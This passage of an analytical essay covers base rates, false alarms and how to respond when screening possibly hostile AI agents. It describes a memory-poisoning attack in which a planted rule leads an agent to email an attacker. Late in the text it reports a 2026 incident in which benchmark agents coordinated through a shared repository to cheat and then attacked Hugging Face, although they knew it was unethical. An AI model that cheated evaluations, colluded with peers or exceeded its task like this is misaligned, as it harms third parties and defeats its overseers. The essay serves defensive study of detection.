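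Over a very long game, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Making errors rarer only delays the first round of retaliation. If each player misreads 1% of the other's moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

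Retaliation can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose an agent attacks every counterpart it flags, and half of the benign ones hit back. In 1,000 meetings it raises 11 alarms, of which one is correct and ten are false, but five of the false alarms are followed by a real attack. If the agent judged its detector by what counterparts did next, it would estimate the detector's precision at 6 in 11, or 55%, instead of 1 in 11, or 9%.

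Molander's remedy is to cooperate sometimes after the other player defects. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a version called generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three. With their payoffs, a player who defects once against it gains 2 points and then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, so on average the defection gains nothing. If the strategy forgave any more often, occasional defection would be profitable. When both players use it, a false alarm leads to only two defections on average before they return to cooperation.

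This generosity loses few points when hostile agents are rare. It scores a third of a point less per round than plain tit-for-tat against an agent that always defects, but it can gain up to 0.75 points against benign agents that also forgive. Boerlijst and colleagues note that generosity does very poorly in a population where most agents always defect.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who defects by mistake does not hit back when the other player retaliates. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works well when the other players have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better when they have. But they studied errors of action, where a player means to cooperate and defects by accident. A false alarm is an error of perception. If Ann wrongly thinks Bob defected first, she sees her own defection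 as justified and isn't contrite. Bob knows he cooperated, so he sees his retaliation as justified too. Boerlijst and colleagues found that after an error of perception, contrite players get into the same long feuds as tit-for-tat players. Contrition might work if Ann told Bob why she had defected and he could prove her wrong, because she would then know that the mistake was hers.

Tests on language models may also miss the distinction between errors of action and false alarms. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write strategies for a tournament in which, in some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. These reversals are errors of action. To study false alarms, an experimenter could leave the moves alone and occasionally misreport one to the other player.

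Feuds that begin with a misperception can also end without a rule of forgiveness. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model two groups whose members know little about past actions and can't tell whether the other group consists of "bad types" who always act badly. In *Cycles of Distrust*, a working-paper version, a feud continues because each side takes the other's bad actions as evidence that it faces extremists. But the longer the history, the more likely it is that somebody made a mistake. If each side has a 1% chance of misreading the other in any round, at least one misreading is more likely than not after 35 rounds. Members who reason correctly eventually conclude that the feud probably began by mistake and is weak evidence about the other side, so one of them tries cooperating again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with both sides defecting, that member would lose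 1 point if the other side was hostile and gain 2 points a round if cooperation resumed.

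## What turns an alarm into good evidence of hostility?

If one agent in 1,000 is hostile, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to make hostility as likely as not, and one of about 9,000 to make it 90% likely. The detector in the 10,000-agent example has a likelihood ratio of 99, so only 9% of the agents it flags are hostile. An agent can improve on this by gathering more evidence or by using what it already knows about a counterpart to set better starting odds. It can also choose a response that makes sense when a flagged counterpart is probably benign.

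### Adding a second test

As with reports to a blacklist, the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so alarms from two tests as good as this one make a counterpart about 91% likely to be hostile. This assumes that the second test works as well on counterparts the first has flagged as on counterparts in general. Suppose it still catches 99% of the hostile ones but repeats 20% of the first test's false alarms. Its likelihood ratio among flagged counterparts is then 0.99 / 0.20, or about 5, and only 33% of the counterparts flagged by both tests are hostile. The second test clears 80 of the 100 or so benign agents that the first flagged, leaving 20 alongside ten hostile ones.

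A developer can discover this only by running the second test on the first test's false alarms, not by measuring each test separately on ordinary benign agents.

Requiring two alarms also lets more hostile agents through. The loss is small when each test catches 99%, but two independent tests that each catch 70% catch only 49% together. The table gives the results for 10,000 agents, ten of them hostile, if each test has a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%:

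| An agent counts as flagged if | Hostile agents flagged | Benign agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 7.0 | 99.9 | 6.5% |
| Both of two tests flag it | 4.9 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Either of two tests flags it | 9.1 | 198.8 | 4.4% |
| At least two of three tests flag it | 7.8 | 3.0 | 72% |

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of attacks on web-browsing agents, describes the same trade-off. If one detector is enough to flag a case, the system catches more attacks but risks more false alarms than if a majority must agree.

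If the tests err independently, the two-out-of-three rule looks like the best in the table, since it catches more hostile agents than one test and raises far fewer false alarms. Its performance depends heavily on that assumption. If one benign agent in 1,000 set off all three tests, those ten agents alone would bring the rule's precision below 40%.

### How much ten opinions are worth

An agent could ask several language models whether a counterpart seems hostile. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate that ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r gives the same figure:

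effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, this approaches 1/r, or 4.8. By this formula, a thousand such judges would be worth less than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found.

The same average correlation between judges can arise in different ways. If a few similar judges share their mistakes, an agent could count them as one vote. But if nearly all the judges are wrong about the same cases, no way of counting votes will help. Hossain and colleagues found that the two patterns favour different voting methods, and they advise using trusted examples to choose a method first.

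Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which grade work against a list of criteria faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Both kinds may have read the criteria too literally or missed unwritten conventions, but the data couldn't separate these explanations. Neither study was about hostility, but both suggest that judges reading the same material will often be wrong on the same cases.

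### Behavioural twins

Sometimes tests fail together because hostile and benign cases produce the same evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looked for AI agents that employees run on work computers without approval. Most of these agents are unauthorised rather than hostile, but detecting them poses the same kind of problem. A typical agent keeps an encrypted connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer. A lot of ordinary software does the same, including npm install, a command that programmers use to download code packages.

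Canale and Soulis call two programs *behavioural twins* if they behave identically and differ only in identity, for instance in which remote service they contact. If one twin is hostile and the other benign, a detector that uses only behaviour must classify them the same way, so it either misses the hostile one or falsely flags the benign one.

One test used 12 synthetic agents and nine benign programs. Three of the benign programs were twins, which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted a service with no language model behind it. One simple behavioural rule caught nine of the agents, and another caught ten. Each also flagged all three twins and npm install, so their precision was 0.69 and 0.71, but more than half of the programs in the test were agents. The rules' likelihood ratios were below 2, so if 1% of programs were agents, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. Twins probably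 make up a smaller share of programs on ordinary computers than in this test, which would improve the rules' results.

The researchers' own detector also checks whether the remote service provides a language model. It caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine benign programs. With so few benign programs, its false positive rate could still be as high as 30%, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the test cases. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary, because it couldn't identify the service.

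Twins limit precision, however many similar tests are run. Suppose the ten hostile agents behave exactly like 20 of the benign ones. Any test of that behaviour will flag both groups at the same rate, so its precision can't exceed one in three. The partly dependent second test also gave 33%, but here a third or fourth test of the same behaviour would add nothing. Exact twins are an extreme case, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer details of behaviour, such as the timing of a language model's responses, might separate some agents from ordinary programs.

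Attacks on an agent's memory raise the same difficulty. An attacker plants a false rule in the agent's stored notes, for example that it should send copies of its reports to an outside auditor. The agent later retrieves the rule and emails the attacker. If the agent can get the attacker's address only from a lookup tool, and the system logs each use of that tool, a successful attack must leave a record of an address lookup followed by an email.

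In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) trained a detector that relies on this pattern. It had an AUROC of 0.99 for telling successful attacks from failed ones, but benign agents also look things up before they send emails, for instance to find a deadline and remind the team about it. Of 4,360 benign sessions, the detector flagged all 1,713 in which a lookup came before an email, and none of the others. In the main experiment, it flagged 57.6% of benign sessions when agents had to consult their memory and 24.7% when they could choose whether to. Even at the lower rate, only 3.85% of alarms would be correct if 1% of sessions were attacks.

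A second test is whether the email goes to someone outside the organisation. At first this seemed to separate attacks perfectly, but only because every benign email in the data was internal. Leong then ran 200 benign sessions in which the agent had to write to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent 129 such emails, and the combined test flagged 58 of them (45%). If a tenth of an organisation's benign sessions involved outside email, the combined test would flag about 4.5% of all benign sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be roughly 18%, which is better but still means that most alarms are false.

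Leong concludes that a useful detector would have to consider the task's purpose or the messages' content, but did not test either approach. A real auditor and an attacker posing as one may receive identical emails. The difference is whether anyone authorised the agent to write to that address. To find out, the agent could check a list of approved recipients or ask its user.

### Screening a higher-risk group

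Another way to raise precision is to screen a group in which hostile agents are more common. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 agents have new accounts, and six of the ten hostile agents are among them. The original detector then gives these results:

| Group | Hostile | Benign | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 6 | 494 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Older accounts | 4 | 9,496 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 4% |
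| All accounts | 10 | 9,990 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |

Screening only the new accounts avoids 95 of the 100 false alarms, but it misses all four hostile agents with older accounts. Checking account age works like a first test with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 4.9%, so it has the same drawbacks as any other first test. The detector can also produce more false alarms on new accounts if it treats unfamiliar agents as suspicious. If it flags 5% of benign new accounts instead of 1%, precision among new accounts falls from 55% to 19%. And hostile agents who learn of the rule may buy older accounts.

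It is tempting to check each agent in proportion to its risk, but Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, shows that this can be no better than checking at random. Suppose there is one hostile agent, and p is the probability that it is a particular agent. Each check picks an agent at random, choosing that agent with probability q, and nobody records who has already passed. It takes 1/q checks on average to reach any given agent, so the expected number of checks needed to find the hostile one is:

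sum of p/q over all agents

If the screener is equally likely to check any of the N agents, q is 1/N and the sum is N. If it checks agents in proportion to their risk, q equals p, every term is 1, and the sum is again N. The second method reaches high-risk agents sooner but wastes many checks on rechecking the same innocent ones.

The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should therefore be screened three times as often. If a single hostile agent had a 60% chance of being among the 500 new accounts, finding it would take an average of 10,000 checks with either of the first two methods and about 6,200 with the square-root rule. The rule needs accurate estimates of risk, which the magazine calls "a tall order". It also applies only when the screener can't remember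 whom it has cleared. An agent that keeps a reliable record can start with the riskiest counterparts and work down the list.

### Verified identity and traceable owners

An agent could also sort counterparts by whether they can prove who they are. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its web requests with a secret key and a website checks the signature against a registered public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes signatures that anyone can verify without contacting the agent or its owner. Credentials can show who is responsible for an agent, too. *AI Identity* (2026) reports on a scheme that binds an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an ID that names the agent's creator, deployer, owner and controller.

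Such credentials would be informative if most benign agents had them and most hostile ones did not. Suppose 90% of benign agents and 20% of hostile ones have a verified identity. The unverified group contains eight hostile agents and 999 benign ones, so 44% of the detector's alarms about that group are correct. The verified group contains two hostile agents and 8,991 benign ones, so only about 2% of alarms are correct.

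Few agents have this kind of identity today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests. If one benign agent in 30 signed its requests and no hostile agent did, a missing signature would multiply the odds of hostility by only 30/29, or about 1.03. But the Index counts products, and a popular product could account for a much larger share of the agents that visit a website.

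*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that counterparties could require an ID before dealing with an agent. That would give benign agents a reason to get an ID, but an agent that insisted on signatures now would turn away most benign counterparts.

A valid signature proves only that the sender controls a key. A hostile owner can register a key, and attackers can steal IDs. *AgentDID* (2026) warns that attackers may reuse valid credentials in the wrong context, and that an agent's own account of what it is doing needs verification. A hijacked agent would pass an identity check because its identity is genuine.

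Identity is more useful when it lasts, because an agent can attach a record of past dealings to it and a blacklisted hostile agent can't simply return under a new name. This works only if new identities are hard to get, unlike ClawHub accounts, which could publish skills once they were a week old.

Sometimes being able to find an agent's owner later is enough. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it did, but not who owns it. The company hosting the agent's language model may have logs linked to the owner's account, but no way to tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic. The two companies made the connection only when their investigations came together.

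Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a faster way to trace an agent to its owner. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read, and the model's host searches a short period of its logs for that phrase. If the owner might rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, the investigator can use something the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The method can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

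An agent can't tell whether a counterpart is hostile just because the counterpart's owner can be traced. Traceability may deter some hostile owners, which would lower the base rate. It also limits the damage from a missed detection, because the model's host could restrict or shut down the hostile agent.

### Responses to weak evidence

A flagged counterpart with a 9% chance of being hostile is worth checking, as a suspicious mammogram is. Whether it is worth excluding depends on what is at stake. Suppose a deal with a benign counterpart gains 10 points, and a deal with a hostile one loses either 50 or 500. The agent can run an independent second test, with the same rates as the first, for one point. Or it can limit its exposure with a smaller deal that keeps 70% of the possible gain and 20% of the possible loss. Its average result after an alarm would be:

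| Response | If a hostile deal loses 50 | If a hostile deal loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the counterpart | 0 | 0 |
| Deal as usual | +4.6 | −36.0 |
| Limit exposure | +5.5 | −2.6 |
| Test again, and deal if it passes | +8.0 | +7.6 |

Testing again is the best response in both columns. Retesting everyone would be wasteful, because a counterpart that has set off no alarm is almost certainly benign, and the extra test would lower the average result from about 10.0 to 8.9. The second test also has to be reasonably independent of the first. If it repeated half of the first test's false alarms, the +8.0 would fall to +3.5, and the agent would do better to deal as usual.

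The easiest response to an alarm is to ask the counterpart to explain itself. The answer helps only if a hostile agent would be less likely to give it than a benign one. Bot-Mod tries to measure this from the wording of the answers, but an agent can also ask for something it can check, such as a signed authorisation from the counterpart's owner. If the answer is inconclusive, the agent can verify the claim independently. If that is impossible or too slow, it can limit what the counterpart could take, for instance by withholding passwords or asking for payment in advance.

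Exclusion and retaliation should come last because they are hard to undo. A wrongly excluded counterpart never gets the chance to show that it is benign, and retaliation against a benign counterpart can start a feud.

Canale and Soulis built a detector that shows employees a notice they must acknowledge, but never blocks an agent. They argue that most employees mean no harm and may not know the rules, and that blocking would push some of them to use AI where the organisation can't see it. Even with a notice, a false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. This approach suits well-meaning people much better than spies or thieves, who could use the notice as a warning.

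### Waiting for more evidence

An agent can also keep watching before it responds. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) analysed how long a company should wait after an intrusion alarm before acting against the user. They derived the optimal waiting time but found it difficult to apply in many situations, so they also developed a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule behaved much like the optimal one and did better than several common policies, including "m-strike" policies, under which the company acts after a set number of alarms.

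*A Network Security Classification Game* models a similar choice for a defender trying to identify what kind of attacker it faces. In one version, the defender sets the number of observations in advance, then compares the number of attacks of one type with a threshold. In the other, it decides after each observation whether to make another.

If a detector's errors are independent from one hour to the next, rechecking a flagged agent with it an hour later is as informative as running an independent second test.

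But waiting gives a hostile counterpart another hour to do harm. Since a flagged counterpart is about ten times as likely to be benign as hostile, waiting is worthwhile if an hour of hostile activity would do less than about ten times the damage of wrongly excluding a benign counterpart. If an intruder can copy a database in minutes, even a short wait is too risky, and it would be safer to suspend access while checking. Waiting also helps little with a behavioural twin, because a program whose normal work set off the first alarm will probably set off another an hour later.

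## When does a low base rate mislead?

When hostile agents are rare, it is often right to dismiss an alarm as probably false. But this reasoning depends on a base rate that fits the agent in question and doesn't shift when the screening changes. Someone who has learned the arithmetic may start to dismiss alarms routinely, which also assumes that an alarm that is probably false isn't worth acting on.

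### Which group does the agent belong to?

A base rate describes a group, and every agent belongs to many groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. One example is Koehler's doubt about whether a city-wide share of Blue cabs applies to one road on one night.

Suppose the detector from the 10,000-agent example flags an agent that has an older account and has just asked for a password. As before, ten agents are hostile, and four of those have older accounts. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 agents ask for passwords, including five hostile ones, and that 40 of the 100 have older accounts, including one hostile one. If the detector's rates are the same in every group, the alarm means very different things:

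| Group | Hostile agents | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Older accounts | 4 of 9,500 | 0.04% | 4% |
| Agents that ask for passwords | 5 of 100 | 5% | 84% |
| Older accounts that ask for passwords | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 72% |

The alarm is probably false according to the first two rows and probably correct according to the last two. The last group fits the agent best because it matches both things known about the agent. But it contains only 40 agents, one of them hostile. If those 40 are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is 0.4% to 12.9%, and the precision could be anything from 31% to 94%. Adding more details would shrink the group further, until the flagged agent was its only member. A sensible compromise is the narrowest group with enough cases for a usable estimate.

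Someone who uses a narrow group's base rate can also count the same evidence twice. If the password request helped set off the alarm, it shouldn't also raise the base rate unless the detector's error rates were measured on agents that ask for passwords. If the detector flags 20% of the benign agents that make such requests, instead of 1%, precision in the third row drops from 84% to 21%.

Often nobody knows the base rate for any suitable group. Anyone who ignores it and treats this detector's alarms as 99% reliable is in effect assuming that half of all agents are hostile. Giving a range and explaining where it comes from is better. For skills published to do harm, a base rate between 0.2% and 5% seemed plausible, so an alarm from this detector about a skill would be between 17% and 84% likely to be correct. A single figure from the middle would hide that uncertainty.

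It can be easier to start with the decision and ask which base rates would change it. This detector's alarms are more likely right than wrong once the base rate passes 1%, so someone who only needs to know whether an alarm is probably right can just judge whether more than one in 100 agents like this one are hostile. If every plausible base rate leads to the same response, the range doesn't need to be narrowed.

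### When screening changes the base rate

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) describes the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather. Drivers are more likely to speed if the police stop patrolling, whereas leaving an umbrella at home doesn't change the chance of rain. The fallacy is named after Crusoe because he behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint and began to fortify his house.

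Tsebelis analyses a game between drivers and the police, and the same game fits a marketplace and the agents that might attack it. Suppose that inspecting an agent costs the marketplace 1 point and always stops an attack, while an attack by an agent it didn't inspect costs it 100. A successful attack earns the attacker 10 points, getting caught costs it 40, and behaving well earns nothing. If the marketplace inspected everyone, nobody would attack and the inspections would be a waste of money. If it inspected nobody, everyone would attack. The only stable outcome is one in which each side's behaviour leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

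attack rate × 100 = 1, so 1% of agents attack

(1 − inspection rate) × 10 = inspection rate × 40, so the marketplace inspects 20% of agents

A low base rate can mislead when inspections are the reason attacks are rare. A new manager might see that only 1% of agents attack and decide that inspections are unnecessary, but without them every attack would succeed.

Raising the penalty doesn't change the long-run attack rate in this game. If a caught attacker lost 90 points instead of 40, the marketplace would inspect only 10% of agents, and 1% would still attack. The attack rate depends on the marketplace's own payoffs, the 1 and the 100, which haven't changed. Tsebelis accepts that a harsher penalty may well reduce offending at first. Once the police notice, they patrol less, and offending recovers. He argues that the players don't need to be very clever for this to happen, because each side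 only has to keep moving towards whatever has been working better.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis disputed whether a single-round, two-player game is an adequate model, and Bianco wanted a repeated game instead. For open groups of agents, the bigger weakness is that the model treats everyone as a potential attacker. Suppose only 0.5% of agents would ever attack, however easy it was. The marketplace would then lose an average of 0.5 points per agent by skipping inspections, which is less than the 1 point it loses by inspecting. It would never inspect anyone, and the base rate would stay at 0.5%. The low-base-rate argument therefore holds when most agents have reasons to behave well that are unrelated to screening and the hostile few can't easily multiply. On ClawHub they could, since twelve accounts published more than 1,000 malicious skills.

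There is some evidence that weak checks attract the wrong applicants. TRUSTe certified websites, which could then display its seal to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman argued that TRUSTe gave out seals without verifying much, and that the sites that sought them were less trustworthy than the rest. He compared over 500,000 leading websites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, another company. He reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others, so the seal should have made visitors trust a site less.

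TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because turning away 12% of applicants won't produce a trustworthy group if the applicants were much worse than average. The two sides were also measuring somewhat different things, since TRUSTe's standards were about privacy. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

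His result shows that untrustworthy sites tend to choose a weak check, not that a weak check increases their total number. That sorting is enough to make a borrowed base rate misleading. If one marketplace tightens its checks and its hostile agents move to a laxer one, the first marketplace's base rate will be far too low for the second. A marketplace that relaxes its own checks can't rely on its old base rate either. It could instead estimate a new one by thoroughly investigating a small random sample of agents, flagged or not, and repeat this whenever it changes its checks.

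### Agents that turn hostile together

Even a correct long-run average can be a poor guide to the next thousand agents if agents tend to turn hostile at the same time. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several of its models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

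OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

The share of agents that were hostile depends on the group, as it did with the flagged agent that asked for a password. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board, but only about 2% of all the agents OpenAI launched, if the total was 30,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Two days earlier, presumably none were attacking Hugging Face, but many were already working on ways to cheat the benchmark, which was a warning sign.

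The agents had a lot in common. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's own report, reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the discussion on the board.

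Hundreds of agents therefore had the same reason to cheat, and the board let one agent's discovery reach all of them within hours. Some agents coordinated others, and one sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

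It is hard to say how much each shared factor contributed, because METR's analysis generally covers only agents that used the board. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But any one of the shared factors would make it unwise to treat the agents as 1,200 separate draws from a population.

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 counterparts a day, all running on the same model. On 999 days out of 1,000, every counterpart is benign, and on the remaining day every one is hostile. The base rate is still 0.1%, and in the long run 9% of the usual detector's alarms are still correct. But the detector raises about ten alarms on an ordinary day, all of them false, and about 990 on the hostile day, all of them correct. Treating each alarm on the hostile day as only 9% likely to be correct would be a serious mistake.

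The number of alarms shows which kind of day it is. If errors are independent, an ordinary day will produce 30 or more alarms only about once in five million days. In practice, a surge could also have a harmless cause, such as an update to a popular model that makes the detector misclassify thousands of benign agents at once. Investigating a handful of the flagged agents should usually reveal the cause, because most alarms in a surge probably have the same one.

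A long record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence when agents resemble one another. If 10,000 independent encounters have all been harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate goes no higher than 0.04%. The formula for judges who share errors gives a rough estimate of how correlation between encounters changes this. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 encounters carry about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 3.7%. This limit also assumes that the record includes the conditions that might turn the agents hostile. Months of easy tasks would be poor evidence about how the same model behaves when its task is impossible and it can talk to a thousand others.

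### Do a detector's error rates stay the same?

Calculations that apply one detector to several base rates usually hold its detection rate and false positive rate fixed. Medical researchers have found that these rates often vary with how common the disease is. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, gathered 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by the share of patients who had the disease. Compared with the quarter where the disease was rarest, the quarter where it was most common had 1.47 times the odds that a sick patient tested positive and 0.47 times the odds that a healthy patient tested negative. They also cite an earlier study of 23 meta-analyses, in which higher prevalence tended to go with more false positives but had no consistent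 relationship with the detection rate. In some cases the rates differed by as much as 40 percentage points.

Suppose that where a disease is rarest, a test detects 80% of cases and has a false positive rate of 10%. Applying the two odds ratios gives a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 19% where the disease is most common, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 4.5. A doctor who took the second pair of rates from a specialist clinic and applied them to a population where 2% of people are ill would calculate a precision of 8%. If the first pair held in that population, the true precision would be 14%. Most positive results would still be false, but fewer than the doctor calculated.

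Prevalence alone can't change a test's false-positive or false-negative rate, but the kinds of sick and healthy people being tested can change with prevalence. Illness is often a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the cut-off. Healthy people at a specialist clinic usually have symptoms that resemble the disease, while most healthy people elsewhere don't.

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models it by shifting a population's average on some continuous trait while keeping the cut-off fixed. As the disease becomes rarer, both the detection rate and the false positive rate fall, and the likelihood ratios can change tenfold. The spectrum effect may not explain everything Murad and colleagues found, though. They point out that the reference tests used to determine who is ill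 can also be wrong, and that these errors can also produce a link between accuracy and prevalence.

The evidence so far suggests that detectors for AI agents will raise more false alarms in real use than in tests, even though attacks are rarer in real use. Medicine is different because studies with high prevalence often recruit patients whom another doctor has already found suspicious, so their healthy patients are hard to tell from sick ones. Tests of agent detectors have a high base rate only because researchers put a lot of attacks in them, and the benign cases are often easier to classify than those in real use. SkillScreen, for instance, wrongly flagged far more benign skills when they came from unfamiliar sources.

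The medical pattern is more likely to appear when a marketplace runs its detector only on agents that others have complained about. The benign agents in that group will tend to look suspicious, so the detector will wrongly flag a larger share of them than it would in a random sample. The detection rate may also fall as hostile agents become rarer, if strict screening has driven out the clumsy ones and left those best at hiding. It is safest to measure the detector's false-positive and detection rates on agents that reach it the same way as those it will screen.

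### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Even if the base rate is right and nine alarms in ten are false, it can be a mistake to ignore them. In the 10,000-agent example, an alarm makes hostility about 90 times as likely as it was before. The rule for whether to respond fits on one line:

act if cost of a missed attack > cost of a false alarm × (1 − precision) / precision

At a precision of 9%, there are about ten false alarms for every real attack. If missing an attack would do more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, it is worth responding to every alarm, even though most responses will be unnecessary.

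English doctors follow official advice based on even lower precision. They use *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), a guideline from NICE, which advises the health service on treatment, to decide which patients with possible cancer symptoms need urgent referral. Few recommendations in the previous version corresponded to a cancer risk below 5%. The guideline group wanted a lower threshold so that doctors would diagnose more cancers. After weighing the financial costs and clinical drawbacks, NICE settled on 3%, with certain exceptions. At that threshold, doctors urgently refer about 32 people without cancer for each person who has it. By the rule above, this makes sense if missing a cancer is more than 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

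The costs in the rule depend on the response being considered. A 3% risk of cancer is enough for a referral, a brain scan or an endoscopy, but not for chemotherapy. The costs should also include those that fall on others. A marketplace that counts only its own losses will exclude too many agents, because benign agents bear much of the harm from a wrongful exclusion.

The rule also applies to each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for limited time. A security officer like the one at Axelsson's site has more alarms than time to investigate them. Even if every alarm passed the test, the officer would still have to choose, starting with the alarms that combine the highest chance of being real with the most damage if they are.
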